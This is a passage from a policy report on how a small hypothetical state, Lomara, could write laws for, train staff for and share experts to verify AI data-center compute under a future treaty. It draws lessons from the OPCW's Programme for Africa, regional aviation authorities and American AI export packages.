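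**Controls.** The kit requires a license to produce Schedule 1 chemicals and an advance declaration for other work with them. Its rules for other chemicals are lighter. Lomara could similarly require every site above 10 MW to register its chips and keep its usage logs for five years, and require notice only from customers who plan a large training run. Customers should give notice 30 days before the run starts, because the enlarged site could finish one within weeks. The kit also requires the authorities to stop or limit an activity if its declaration shows that it conflicts with the treaty, and Lomara's authority would need the same power.

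Entry is more difficult because, although the kit makes obstructing an inspection a crime, a person who merely refuses consent to an international inspection commits no offence unless there is a search warrant. Lomara would need a judge who can issue a warrant within hours, because otherwise someone could delete the logs while inspectors wait outside. Lomara could also make consent to inspections a condition of the site's license.

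**Prohibitions.** The ban should follow the chemical model and apply whatever equipment the customer uses. Otherwise customers could legally get around the treaty by using a new type of chip that the regulations don't yet mention. The act should also forbid splitting a run into smaller ones to stay below the limit. It should bind the government too, because Lomara's ministries and state university may one day buy AI accelerators. Sims describes how campaigners won a clause in Britain's Chemical Weapons Act that binds ministers, soldiers and government scientists like everyone else.

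**Penalties.** A fixed fine of, say, $100,000 would not deter a company that could hide chips worth millions, so the fine should be a multiple of the value of the undeclared chips or of the rent the customer paid. People who knowingly sign a false declaration should face prison. A late form should bring only a small administrative fine, or managers will be afraid to correct honest mistakes. As in the kit, the act should punish officials who leak confidential information. A company is more likely to hand over its customer records if the official reading them can go to prison for selling them.

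**Acts abroad.** The chemical rule extends a state's criminal law to its own citizens in other countries. Lomara should include this, but foreigners who train models in Lomara without ever going there are a more pressing problem. Lomara's act should treat a training run as taking place where the chips are. Since Lomara can't arrest a customer in another country, the act should require the operator to cut off anyone who breaks the rules. No contract or investment agreement should exempt a site from treaty inspections. Saudi Arabia's draft law on foreign-run data centers might create such an exemption.

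**Regulations.** The minister would set the limits in FLOP and number of chips, and could make them stricter than the treaty's but not looser. If the treaty's limits changed and the minister did not act within 90 days, the new limits would apply automatically once published in the official gazette. Lomara's constitutional lawyers would have to confirm that parliament can allow this. If they object, the act could instead require the minister to issue the regulation within 90 days and let a court enforce the deadline.

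**National Authority.** The kit leaves the choice of authority, its powers and its budget to regulations, which makes the authority easy to reorganize. It would be safer for Lomara to put them in the act. Otherwise a minister could move the authority into the energy ministry by signing a new regulation, and it would lose its independence.

The act should take effect in two stages. The register, the usage logs and the powers of Lomara's own officials could start a few months after the vote. The treaty's limits and the foreign inspectors' right of entry would start only when a treaty binds Lomara, so parliament could pass the act before a treaty exists. If the bill stalls, license conditions would still give the government records to check, but it could not imprison anyone for falsifying them unless the penal code already covers false statements to officials.

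## Training officials: the OPCW's courses and its Programme for Africa

Lomara's act would give its officials the right to demand records and enter the data center, but hardly any of them would have done either before. Chemical weapons officials in small ministries often start with just as little experience. The OPCW trains them through courses, placements and exchanges, and since 2008 it has run a separate programme for its African members, about half of which still lack a full set of laws implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention.

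### What the courses teach

The OPCW offers national authorities a general course on the Convention, a course on declarations and inspections, training for customs instructors and a mentorship scheme that pairs two authorities. It also runs laboratory courses for chemists.

The OPCW's course on declarations and inspections is the closest to what an AI authority would need. It ran online for about two weeks in April 2025. Officials reviewed what a state must declare and how it receives inspectors, heard about recent changes and asked questions about their own work. Only four Africans took part, one each from Burundi, the Gambia, Kenya and Morocco.

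An online course saves on flights and lets officials stay at work, but it can't give them practice in escorting inspectors around a plant. Meeting in person costs more. In its *Call for Nominations for the Twenty-Fourth Regional Meeting of National Authorities* (2026), the OPCW offered to cover travel, hotel, meals, medical insurance and a small allowance for one delegate per state to attend the African authorities' meeting in Monrovia in June 2026. The home government pays the delegate's salary and does without them for a week.

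The paid trip probably helps attendance. Authorities from 34 African states met in Addis Ababa in 2019 (OPCW, 2019), and authorities from 39 met in Yaoundé in 2024. The online meeting in between drew 21 states (OPCW, *National Authorities from Africa explore ways to improve CWC implementation*, 2021), though the pandemic may explain some of the drop.

There are too many customs officers for the OPCW to train individually, so it trains their instructors. It wants customs academies to add a module on trade in the chemicals listed in the Convention and to have someone ready to teach it. In December 2024 the OPCW and the World Customs Organization held a workshop in Luanda, Angola, for 39 people from Portuguese-speaking countries, 21 of them from six African states. If Lomara sent two instructors to such a workshop, its academy added the module, and each instructor taught four classes of 25 officers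 a year, 200 officers a year would learn the rules instead of only the two instructors.

The laboratory courses take longer to produce results because the skill needs practice. Chemists learn to separate a mixture with a gas chromatograph and identify its parts with a mass spectrometer, which sorts the fragments of each molecule by mass. The courses range from three days for beginners to a two-week course in Hyderabad, India, which 15 Africans attended in September 2024. The best laboratories can take the OPCW's proficiency tests and, if they pass, join the network that analyzes real samples. A British-funded project to prepare laboratories in Kenya, Nigeria and Latin America finished its sixth phase in March 2025, but the Kenyan and Nigerian laboratories had still not qualified. An Algerian laboratory qualified in 2024, the first in Africa since 2006. In December 2024 the OPCW also started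 a course on maintaining laboratory instruments, with seven African participants.

The longest course is the Associate Programme, which ran from 29 July to 26 September in 2024. Its 29 participants, from 29 countries, 11 of them African, trained at the OPCW's headquarters and at universities, then worked in pairs at chemical plants in 11 countries. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, said the goal was a network of professionals who could help their national authorities directly (OPCW, 2024). A placement teaches an official how a plant works from the operator's side, which is hard to learn on inspection visits. But the full programme takes about 44 working days, a fifth of the staff time that would be needed each year to verify Lomara's 100 MW site.

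### India and Kenya, 2024

In the mentorship scheme, an authority that already carries out the Convention well advises one that is still being set up. India and Kenya began their exchange in early 2024, with India as the mentor. Kenya was a natural candidate because it had belonged to the Convention since 1997 without passing a law on it. Indian officials have plenty of practice because they have to gather declarations from chemical companies across the country.

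An Indian delegation made the first visit, to Nairobi from 3 to 7 June, and the OPCW sponsored the trip, according to the High Commission of India, Nairobi's *Visit of a delegation from India’s National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention*. Indra Mallo, a joint secretary at India's authority, led the delegation. Kenya's Government Chemist, an office under the interior ministry that serves as the country's National Authority, hosted it.

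TV47's *OPCW Mentorship and Partnership Between India and Kenya Held in Nairobi* lists the other participants, who included the foreign ministry, the Attorney General's office, the revenue and ports authorities, the disaster management unit, the Technical University of Kenya and the manufacturers' association. Bringing them together may have been the most useful part of the week, because the revenue authority knows what chemicals enter the country, the manufacturers know who uses them, and the Attorney General's lawyers have a say in the draft law. A small office can struggle to assemble these people on its own, and a foreign delegation gives it a reason to do so.

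In July India told the OPCW's Executive Council that the exchange was going well and offered to mentor other states. Four officials from Kenya's interior ministry made the return visit to India from 23 to 27 September. Informatics, an Indian government publication, reported that they spent the first day in New Delhi with the head of India's authority, Mukhmeet Singh Bhatia, and that Kenya was still setting up its legal and administrative framework.

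In the following months, a Kenyan official also took the online course on declarations, and the OPCW worked with Kenya on a National Implementation Framework, a step-by-step guide to carrying out the Convention. In July 2025, ten months after the return visit, Kenya still had only a draft law.

That evidence is not enough to call the exchange a failure. Ten months is a short time for a bill, and neither authority controls the Kenyan parliament. The four officials may also handle declarations better now, which a count of laws would not show. But two weeks of visits were unlikely to solve a problem that had lasted 27 years, and much of the benefit now depends on whether the four stay in their jobs.

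The scheme is also small. In the year to May 2025, India and Kenya were the only pair that the OPCW (2025) reported as completing an exchange in Africa. The OPCW said that Sri Lanka's authority made a return visit in the same period as Kenya's, and that Britain and Ghana were preparing an exchange. Algeria and Morocco had offered to mentor others.

### What staff turnover does to training

Suppose a share *q* of an office's trained staff leaves every year. After *t* years, the share still there is

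(1 − q)^t

The table applies this to a group of 20 officials who take a course together. The departure rates are assumptions because ministries seldom publish theirs.

| Leaving each year | Still there after three years | Still there after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| 25% | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| 40% | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

If 25% of an authority's staff leave each year and it sends them on a course once every three years, more than half of those trained will have left before the next course. Training instructors helps only if they stay. If an academy has one instructor who can teach the module, there is a 58% chance that this person will have left after three years. The chance that all of them will have left is 33% with two instructors and 19% with three. An academy should therefore send at least two, even if the organizers would rather give the second place to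 another country.

Between October 2024 and April 2025, the OPCW ran a four-part course on investigating chemical incidents for police from French-speaking African states. Attendance fell from 18 participants in the first part to 14 in the last. Some of the four may have been busy that week, but a long course needs more people at the start than are needed at the end.

The OPCW tried to deal with the loss of trained staff in its *Sixth Phase of the Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa* (2023), the plan for 2023 to 2025. Each participant receives a simple plan for what to do after the course, such as reporting to the national authority and passing on the material to colleagues. Each authority is expected to keep a database of everyone the OPCW has trained, so that it can call on them later. This is sensible, because a customs officer who moves to the port police is still useful if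 somebody knows where to find them. But the office that maintains the database is the same one that keeps losing staff, and a new official may not know that the database exists.

People outside government could provide some continuity. Mapako (2024), in *Strengthening the Chemical Weapons Convention in Africa*, argues that the OPCW should work more closely with African civil society organizations. Mapako works for one, and so has an interest in the advice. But a university lecturer who took part in one exchange may still be at the same university after the ministry's whole team has changed.

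### How the Programme for Africa works

The OPCW created the Programme in 2007 to give some direction to its work with African members. It planned to run the Programme for three years from January 2008, but has repeatedly extended it by three years. The sixth phase ended in December 2025, and the seventh runs from 2026 to 2028.

The OPCW begins each new phase by asking African member states what they need. For the sixth phase, it sent them a survey in March 2022, discussed the answers with their national authorities in June and consulted their ambassadors in the autumn. The national authorities endorsed the plan in November. For the seventh, it sent the survey in March 2025 and scheduled similar discussions for June and November. South Africa, speaking for the African states at the Executive Council that autumn, welcomed the consultation and thanked the donors.

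Asking states what they need gives them a stake in the plan, but an authority can ask only for help it knows it needs, and officials may prefer courses that involve travel. An outside review like the IAEA's would probably find more gaps, but it takes far more work per state and would be hard to do in 52 countries at once.

A steering committee monitors and advises the Programme. In 2025 it had ten African members and was chaired by Cameroon's ambassador. Donors also take part. At its two meetings in 2024, the delegations that spoke mostly praised the Programme and promised further support. The praise was probably sincere, but a committee of recipients and donors has little reason to ask whether a course changed anything.

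The OPCW's regular budget, to which every member must contribute, pays for the basic activities, and donations pay for additional ones. The OPCW's *Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) lists Canada, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain, the United States and the European Union as donors. Other members have helped by hosting events. The donations vary greatly in size. According to the OPCW's *Africa Programme* page, the Czech Republic gave 300,000 koruna, about €12,000, for emergency training in Africa. The OPCW also announced a British contribution of more than €1.1 million to its trust funds, though this may not all be for Africa.

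Donors can also choose what to fund. In July 2024 the OPCW asked its members to contribute to ten new projects, which covered controls on the chemical trade, responses to chemical attacks, and laboratories. None was mainly about passing laws or preparing declarations, so funding for that work would have to come from the regular budget or other donations.

### One year of activity

Between June 2024 and May 2025, the OPCW counted 58 events with about 850 African participants from 46 states. It organized 26 of them specifically for Africa, and the rest also included people from other regions. The OPCW's total of 67 for calendar year 2024 included support activities as well as events, so the two figures don't show a decline.

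The 850 participants probably include some people counted more than once, because some courses have several parts that the same group attends. Participation was also uneven. Benin, the Central African Republic, Comoros, Gabon, Guinea and Mali, all African members, sent nobody. Where the OPCW names the countries that took part, Uganda appears 30 times, while Chad, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea and Eswatini each appear once, at a conference on legislation.

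The Programme had seven objectives. The table shows the number of entries in the OPCW's list of activities for the first five. The other two cover research and conferences on peaceful chemistry, and the Programme's publicity and partnerships.

| Objective | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the Convention at home | 7 | Online course on declarations |
| Controlling trade in toxic chemicals | 4 | Workshop for customs academies in Luanda |
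| Protection and emergency response | 22 | Hospital courses in Morocco and Kenya |
| Chemical safety and security | 8 | Laboratory safety workshops in Milan |
| Laboratories | 13 | Two-week analysis course in Pretoria |

Emergency response accounts for 22 of the 54 entries. The real imbalance may be smaller, since the police course makes up four of them. But attendance also favored emergency response. One emergency course at a training center in Uganda had 35 participants, nearly nine times as many as the course on declarations.

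This is a legitimate use of the money, because the Convention promises its members help against chemical attacks and African states named emergency response as one of their priorities. A country with no declarable chemical plants has little use for a course on declaring them, but almost every country has a port or factory where a tank could burst. For anyone citing the Programme as a model for training verification officials, however, the 11 entries in the first two rows are the most relevant.

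The most important of the 11 was probably the conference on legislation that the OPCW and Namibia's government held in Windhoek on 28 and 29 April 2025. It was attended by 53 representatives from 23 African states, most apparently from countries that hadn't yet put the whole Convention into national law. The OPCW's Deputy Director-General, Odette Melono, told them that only 48% of African members had the relevant legislation and that 27 had reported partial laws or none.

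The delegates discussed how to win support for a bill, how parliaments handle one, and case studies from countries that had passed a law. This was more useful than another drafting course would have been, because most of the states without a law already had a draft. The day after the conference, the OPCW's lawyers went through Namibia's draft with 12 officials from the country's ministries.

### Did the laws follow?

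Legislation is the part of the Programme where outsiders can most easily compare activity with results, because the sixth phase had a numerical target and the OPCW published the starting point. The July 2025 figures come from the OPCW's overview of Article VII, discussed earlier.

| African members with | January 2023 | July 2025 | Target for December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All initial measures | 23 | 25 | 28 |
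| Some of them | 10 | 11 | |
| None reported | 19 | 16 | |

When the sixth phase began, after 15 years of the Programme, fewer than half of the 52 states had all the initial measures. Over the next two and a half years the number rose by two. At that rate, the last of the remaining 27 states would not have them all until about 2059. To meet the target, three more states would have had to complete the measures in the last five months of 2025.

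The table can't show how many of the 23 complete sets of laws the first five phases helped bring about. It also depends on what governments report, so a state can move out of the bottom row by sending in an old law that the OPCW had never received.

Two more states completed their laws while the Programme was running, but nobody can tell from these figures whether it made a difference. Those states might have completed their laws anyway, perhaps because a new minister cared about the subject. It's also possible that without the Programme no state would have finished, or that some would have repealed what they had. Every African member was eligible for help, and there is no similar group of states that went without it to compare them with.

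Comparing heavy users of the Programme with light ones doesn't solve this, because a state without a law may receive more help because it needs it. Kenyans took part in 28 of the 54 listed activities, and Kenya had no law, but that doesn't show that the training doesn't work.

The OPCW can't give all states intensive legal help at once, so it could get better evidence by choosing at random which ones receive it first. Even then, few states would complete their laws. Of the 29 states that lacked a complete set of laws in January 2023, two finished within 30 months, about 7%. Suppose the OPCW gave intensive help to 13 of the remaining 27 and this tripled their chances to 21%. Over the next 30 months, it could expect about three laws from those 13 states and one from the other 14, a difference that could easily be luck. The OPCW would learn more by recording when each bill reaches the cabinet,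 the parliament and the committee, because there would be many more steps than laws to compare.

For other objectives, the plan makes it hard to find out whether the training worked. It lists short-term results, such as customs officers from 15 states learning the rules, separately from long-term ones, such as 15 states being able to enforce them. The short-term and long-term numbers are the same for customs enforcement, customs academies, customs laboratories and hospitals, so on paper every state that takes the training becomes capable. The OPCW said it would assess the effects "in due course", with the help of the participants and their authorities.

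Some of that work began after the phase had ended. In Monrovia, the OPCW planned to present a preliminary assessment of what customs officials had done with their post-training plans, with accounts from two of the states. It also asked speakers to describe specific actions that had resulted from its training. This is an improvement on counting participants, although the states that volunteer to speak are likely to be the ones with results to report.

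The seventh phase of the Programme for Africa began in January 2026, and the Executive Council noted the Director-General's plan for it in March, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). The Monrovia programme included a session on progress with national laws and another on the mentorship scheme, which the OPCW wants authorities to use to improve their relations with other ministries. Chemical safety is still covered, with a three-day seminar planned for Seychelles in October, according to the OPCW's *Call for Nominations for a Regional Seminar on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026).

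The number of laws is also a poor measure of the Programme as a whole. A chemist who can identify a nerve agent is useful even if parliament has not acted, and a country can have every initial measure in law but no one who knows how to fill in a declaration.

### A training sequence for AI compute officials

No organization yet trains officials to verify AI compute for a treaty, so the training sequence below is a proposal. It is for the nine people in Lomara's authority and borrows from the OPCW's methods, but each stage ends with a test, because a certificate of attendance would not show whether an official had learned the material.

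| Stage | Who | Length | What they learn | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basics | All nine staff | 3 days, online | Lomara's act, the register, the rules on secrecy | Find three planted errors in the declaration of an invented site |
| 2. Counting chips | Declarations officer, two inspectors, two customs instructors | 5 days at the port and the data center | Serial-number lists, random samples, signs of fake servers | Check 59 randomly chosen chips in five hours |
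| 3. Reading records | Data center engineer and one inspector | 20 working days at a computing center abroad | Job logs, utilization, comparison with bills and power use | Find a training run that the teachers have hidden in a month of logs |
| 4. Mentorship | Head, lawyer, declarations officer, engineer | 5 days in Lomara, then 5 days abroad for two of them | Escorting inspectors, settling disputes over access, writing reports | Draft the report on a past inspection and compare it with the mentor's |
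| 5. Mock inspection | All nine staff | 2 days | Working together under pressure | Get inspectors to the racks with one day's warning |

The authority's staff would spend 130 days on this, about 8% of the office's working time in its first year. The two customs instructors would add ten days and then teach the officers at the port.

The training should start soon after the authority gets a right to the company's records, through the act or a license condition. Officials who learn to read job logs and then wait two years to see any will have forgotten most of what they learned. The company may also refuse to let officials practice in its data center until it is legally required to.

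If states agree a treaty, the first stage will need an extra day to cover the treaty's forms and deadlines. The other stages can stay much as they are.

The third stage is the hardest to arrange. The OPCW can send trainees to chemical plants in many countries because it has long-standing partners in the industry. Lomara would have to find a university or national laboratory that runs a large cluster of accelerators and would let foreign officials see its logs, probably with the users' names removed. It should not accept a placement from the company that owns the data center beside the dam, however convenient, since the officials would learn to see the records as the company does and the company might recruit them.

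The mentor in the fourth stage could be a nuclear or chemical weapons authority that regularly receives inspectors. It could teach Lomara's officials how to handle a visit, though not how to read the company's logs. A mentor from a country with a similar budget may be more useful than one from a rich country, because its methods will be easier to copy.

Then the training has to continue. If a quarter of the staff leaves each year, Lomara will have two or three newcomers annually, too few for a classroom course. They could take the first stage online and learn to count chips on a real visit with an experienced inspector. Repeating the mock inspection every year would show whether they had learned enough. If one newcomer is an inspector and another an engineer, the yearly training takes about 50 days of staff time.

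Lomara could try to keep its engineer by requiring anyone who completes the third stage to stay for two years or repay the cost, but that might put off good candidates, and the company hiring the engineer could easily pay the bill. Sending an inspector through the same stage would protect Lomara better. If each has a 40% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing both is only 16%. Training a third person would take another 20 days and reduce the chance of losing all three to about 6%.

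## Sharing experts among small states

A third person who can read job logs would be a useful backup for Lomara, but checking one site's usage records takes only about 36 days of work a year. The rest of the authority's 7.25 posts would also be underused, because one site requires only about one person-year of verification work.

A state should probably not build a full authority if it has one large site, no second site under construction and little prospect of keeping two data center engineers. A state with four or more sites could keep its own technical team busy. For states in between, the choice depends on whether other host states are willing to share experts.

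### Who decides and who is responsible

Small states could share a laboratory, a roster of experts or a joint inspection body, or one state's authority could carry out verification for several others. For AI compute, these arrangements are still proposals.

| Arrangement | What the states share | Who has power over the site | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Tests of suspect chips, analysis of job logs | The host state; the laboratory only reports its findings | The host state, if it acts on a wrong result |
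| Roster | Named experts for a few weeks | The host state, which appoints them for each visit | The host state |
| Joint body | Permanent inspectors | The body, once each parliament has passed an act | The host state to the treaty's members, and the body to the states that own it |
| One state's authority | A neighbor's staff | The neighbor, as far as the host's law allows | The host state to the treaty's members, and the neighbor under their contract |

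As with hired contractors, the host state stays responsible in every case. If a shared team miscounted the chips at the dam, Lomara would be the one that had submitted a false declaration. It could demand compensation from the team's owners, but the breach would remain its own. Lomara therefore needs someone at home who understands the team's report well enough to question it before signing.

### The Algerian laboratory

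In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories for analysing environmental samples, in 24 countries, according to its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). The other 169 members had no such laboratory.

In Algeria, the forensic institute of the National Gendarmerie, a police force, asked for help in 2014. OPCW experts assessed the institute and wrote an action plan, according to the OPCW (2024). The institute's chemists trained at a Finnish laboratory that had already qualified, and in 2023 a German military institute became its partner, with money from the European Union.

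To qualify, a laboratory must identify chemicals that testers have hidden in samples. It gets an A for finding them all and a B for missing one. Its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024) lists the Algerian laboratory's grades as a D in 2021, a B in 2022 and two As in 2023. The laboratory qualified in April 2024, ten years after asking for help. It then helped run a course in Algiers on sampling in contaminated places.

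Algeria's laboratory didn't keep its status for long. In the test that ended in August 2025, it found six of the seven hidden chemicals, which would normally earn a B. But the OPCW (2025) gave it an F because it also reported a chemical that the testers counted as a false positive. By March 2026 it was no longer on the list. The list doesn't give a reason, but the F is probably why. Suspended laboratories stay on the list, so Algeria's has probably lost its status altogether. It can try to qualify again.

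The OPCW can drop a laboratory for reporting one wrong chemical, even after ten years of work, because a false positive could lead it to accuse an innocent state of making chemical weapons. A shared AI laboratory could do similar damage by reporting a secret training run that never took place. Its engineers should take a test every year on job logs from an invented site, including some with no hidden run, to see whether anyone reports one.

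Small states would also need a second laboratory in reserve. In results the OPCW (2026) published in March, laboratories in Nigeria and South Africa each got a B, so As in their next two tests would qualify them. A Moroccan police laboratory partnered with an American national laboratory found all seven chemicals in an unscored trial, while Kenya's laboratory found three. Kenya and Nigeria had received help from the same British-funded project, which began in 2019, so the difference between their results must have come partly from the laboratories themselves.

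### The instructors at Jinja

Since 2016 the OPCW has held courses in Jinja, Uganda, for members of the East African Community, a regional bloc. The courses teach police, soldiers and firefighters how to respond to a release of toxic chemicals. Britain and the Czech Republic have supported them with money and trainers. According to The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, the Czech Republic also donated the training equipment, which stayed in Jinja for later courses.

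East African instructors taught for the first time at the fourth course, in 2019 (OPCW, 2019). The following year 12 more people from Burundi, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda trained as instructors. In 2022 instructors from Burundi, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda, together with OPCW experts, taught 26 people from five countries in and around the Horn of Africa (OPCW, 2022). Nigeria is outside East Africa, so a roster like this can expand beyond the region where it began.

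The arrangement needed no new law because instructors have no power over anyone, and each government decides what to do with what its officials have learned. That probably explains why it grew so easily, but it also means that Jinja is a model for training AI inspectors, not for sending them into data centers.

The region could staff the course but had not shown that it could pay for it. Britain and the Czech Republic were still supporting the project in its ninth year. The course was supposed to take place every year, according to the Daily Monitor's *Chemical emergency response training vital for security*, but the December 2024 course was only the seventh in nine years. The pandemic may explain the gaps.

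### Airline safety in the Caribbean and East Africa

Aviation offers better evidence on joint inspection because outsiders audit the results. The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA) oversees airline safety for six small island states: Saint Lucia, Dominica, Grenada, Antigua and Barbuda, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. According to ATC Network's *ECCAA*, ministers signed the founding agreement in October 2003, but it took legal effect in each state only after that state's parliament passed an act. Five parliaments had done so by October 2004. The founders wanted the authority to fund itself. The states must still meet the standards of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation.

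In 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed the ECCAA and made 14 recommendations. The region's heads of government said that it had fully dealt with 11 of them by the following spring and that the other three needed changes in the law (Caribbean News Global). In May 2020 the FAA moved all six states to Category 2, its rating for countries that fall short of international safety standards. Their airlines could keep their existing routes to the United States but not open new ones (FAA 2020).

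The FAA didn't publish its detailed findings, so the three missing legal changes are only the probable cause. If they were the cause, the shared experts had done most of what they could and were waiting for politicians to make the legal changes. ch-aviation reported that Montserrat, a British territory in the same regional organization, kept its Category 1 rating because Britain's aviation authority oversees it. A territory gives up less by accepting another authority's oversight than an independent country would.

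The ECCAA has improved since then. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that audits states' oversight, sent a mission in November 2023, and the authority's score rose significantly, according to a working paper on ICAO's site. The St Vincent Times reported that the official findings put the authority above the regional average for aircraft safety, staff licensing and flight operations. ICAO also has a single assistance plan for the six states, which is easier to run than six plans. But Antigua's aviation minister still described Category 1 as a goal while the country was preparing for a later audit, the Antigua News Room reported.

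The East African Community gave its regional aviation agency, in Entebbe, less power. The agency drafts common rules and helps countries borrow one another's inspectors, while each country's own authority licenses its airlines and gets its own audit score. Kenya could therefore win the FAA's Category 1 rating in 2017 without waiting for its neighbors. But the weaker authorities still have to do the whole job of regulating their airlines.

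A shared AI team could combine the two models. It would carry out inspections in member states that had passed the agreed act and give only training and advice in the others. A delay in one country's parliament would then not delay inspections elsewhere.

### One coordinator for the Caribbean

The Caribbean's programme for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, shared even less than the East African agency did. From 2009 the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) had one regional coordinator for the resolution, with support from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The coordinator could help many small governments draft export controls and seek foreign funding for port security, which they wanted anyway because of drug and gun smuggling.

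The coordinator could advise a government but not inspect a port or make a minister introduce a bill, and the work depended on outside funding. Such a coordinator would be useful to Lomara in the first year or two, when several governments need the same draft law, but after that somebody has to inspect the servers in person.

### Eight states with one site each

Suppose Lomara and seven other states each have one 100 MW site. If each built the authority proposed earlier, they would need 58 posts in total, 38 of them technical.

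Small states could instead share one team and keep a small office in each capital. The office would have a full-time legal officer, who signs declarations and deals with the inspectorate, and a half-time customs official, who checks new shipments, helps with reports and covers for the legal officer. These two would do 60 of the 208 days of work each site needs.

That leaves 148 days per site, or 1,184 for all eight. Four people would visit each site every quarter, which makes 128 trips a year, and two days of travel per trip would add 256 days. The total is

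8 × 148 + 128 × 2 = 1,440 days.

Seven inspectors and engineers could just about do this, but eight would allow time for training and sick leave. The eight would be four inspectors, three data center engineers and an electrical engineer. The team would also have an information security officer, a head and an administrator.

| | Eight separate authorities | One shared team |
|---|---|---|
| Technical posts | 38 | 9 |
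| Other posts in the capitals | 20 | 12 |
| Head and administrator of the team | – | 2 |
| Total posts | 58 | 23 |
| Data center engineers | 8, one in each state | 3, for all states |
| Yearly cost | $2.9 million | $1.9 million |

The costs are invented figures of $50,000 a year for an ordinary post, $100,000 for a post in the shared team and $1,500 per trip. Even at double pay, the shared team costs about a third less, and the higher salaries should make it harder for data center companies to hire away its engineers.

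Sharing also makes the loss of an engineer easier to bear. If each engineer has a 40% chance of leaving in a given year, as assumed earlier, there is a 98% chance that at least one of eight separate authorities will lose its only engineer that year, but only about a 6% chance that a shared team of three will lose them all. If the shared team does lose all three, however, or if the member states quarrel and stop paying for it, all eight lose their experts at once.

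Another weakness is that a shared engineer may be a day's flight away when the inspectorate announces a short-notice visit. The legal officer would have to let the inspectors in and stay with them until the team arrived, so the officers in all eight capitals would need to practice this every year.

### Objections to sharing

Lomara may not want an inspector from a neighbor with which it has a border dispute. OPCW members face the same problem and can reject a proposed inspector in advance, but not once the inspector arrives. The shared team could adopt this rule and never pair two inspectors from the same country. It should hire its own staff instead of borrowing officials from ministries, because borrowed officials' careers depend on their home governments.

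The team could learn trade secrets at eight sites whose operators may compete for the same customers. Each state should therefore keep its own register and usage records, and the team should read them there. Punishing leaks would be harder than preventing them, because international staff often have immunity from local courts. If an inspector sold a customer list, Lomara might be unable to prosecute, so the founding agreement should waive immunity for leaks. A company might still trust a shared team more than it trusts its host government, since the team is less likely to pass secrets to a local competitor.

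Equal shares would come to about $237,000 for each of the eight states. That matches the work, since a small site takes almost as long to inspect as a large one, but it is harder for the poorest member. If two states stopped paying, the team would lose a quarter of its income. It should keep visiting them, because otherwise the other treaty members could no longer monitor those states' data centers. Taking away a late payer's vote on the budget would be safer, and the team should keep six months of costs in reserve.

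Lomara, as host, could block the team by delaying its visas or quietly telling the site's guards to refuse entry. The agreement should give every team member a visa for several years and require the head of the team to tell the international inspectorate about any refusal that lasts longer than three days. The team still couldn't force its way in, because only Lomara's police can do that. But people abroad would learn of a blocked visit, whereas a minister could cancel a visit by Lomara's own inspectors without anyone outside the country noticing.

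The last objection seems the most serious, since a contract can largely settle questions of money and secrecy. A regional agreement will not stop a government determined to hide a site, and the other treaty members would need to put pressure on that government directly.

### Regional bodies in 2026

No regional organization appears to offer inspectors for AI compute. The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy is mostly about development, skills and ethics. The Union's role in chemical weapons work has been mainly political. Its Commission held coordination meetings with the OPCW in December 2024 and May 2025, and spoke by video link at the Windhoek conference on legislation. The OPCW put stronger regional and subregional networks on the agenda of the African authorities' meeting in June 2026, so expert sharing may develop first among those authorities.

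The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a voluntary guide to AI governance, and in 2025 its members backed a regional network on AI safety. Members could use that network to share staff, which would help Malaysia, with its large data centers. CARICOM can offer its experience with the 1540 coordinator and, through its eastern members, with a joint inspectorate, but neither provides a team that can read a job log.

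The international network of AI safety institutes has more of the technical skills. Nine countries and the European Union founded it in November 2024, and Kenya was the only African founder. Its members test AI models but don't count chips in other countries. The network could write the yearly test for shared engineers, because its staff know what a training run looks like in the records.

Regional inspectorates such as Euratom in Europe and the Brazilian-Argentine agency already exist for nuclear material, but states with AI data centers would have to start their own. Lomara could begin with one partner instead of seven. The two states could share a team with two data center engineers and keep a small office in each capital, which would take 10.75 posts instead of 14.5.

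## Choosing among American, Chinese and multilateral offers

Lomara and a neighbor could share two data center engineers, but the engineers would first have to learn to read a job log, and neither country has anyone to teach them. The United States, China and several international organizations already run AI programs for other countries, so Lomara's ministers would probably ask them for help first.

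These programmes could supply five kinds of help. Hardware means chips, servers and buildings, and cloud access means time on someone else's machines. User training teaches people to use AI systems. Regulatory skills let a government write and enforce rules on matters such as privacy or unfair automated decisions. Verification skills, the kind Lomara's authority needs, include counting accelerators, reading usage logs and receiving inspectors. The main providers' published plans cover the first four kinds in varying amounts but omit verification skills.

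### The American packages and chip licenses

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, directing the US Commerce Department to promote American AI abroad in complete packages. The American AI Exports Program, which carries out the order, is now called the American SI Exports Program because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

Each package in the American AI Exports Program comes from a group of companies and has five layers: chips and servers, data pipelines, AI models, cybersecurity, and applications for fields such as education or health care. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, companies under Chinese control can't take part. The Commerce Department presumes that a package has enough US content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware is of US origin. It prefers proposals for markets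 where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology.

Companies submitted 78 applications to the programme, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department picked 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM. Selection gives a group government support but no export contract (The Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*). American commercial diplomats will show the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu", and the chosen groups get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). From 30 November, companies could also apply for support for a single deal without offering all five layers.

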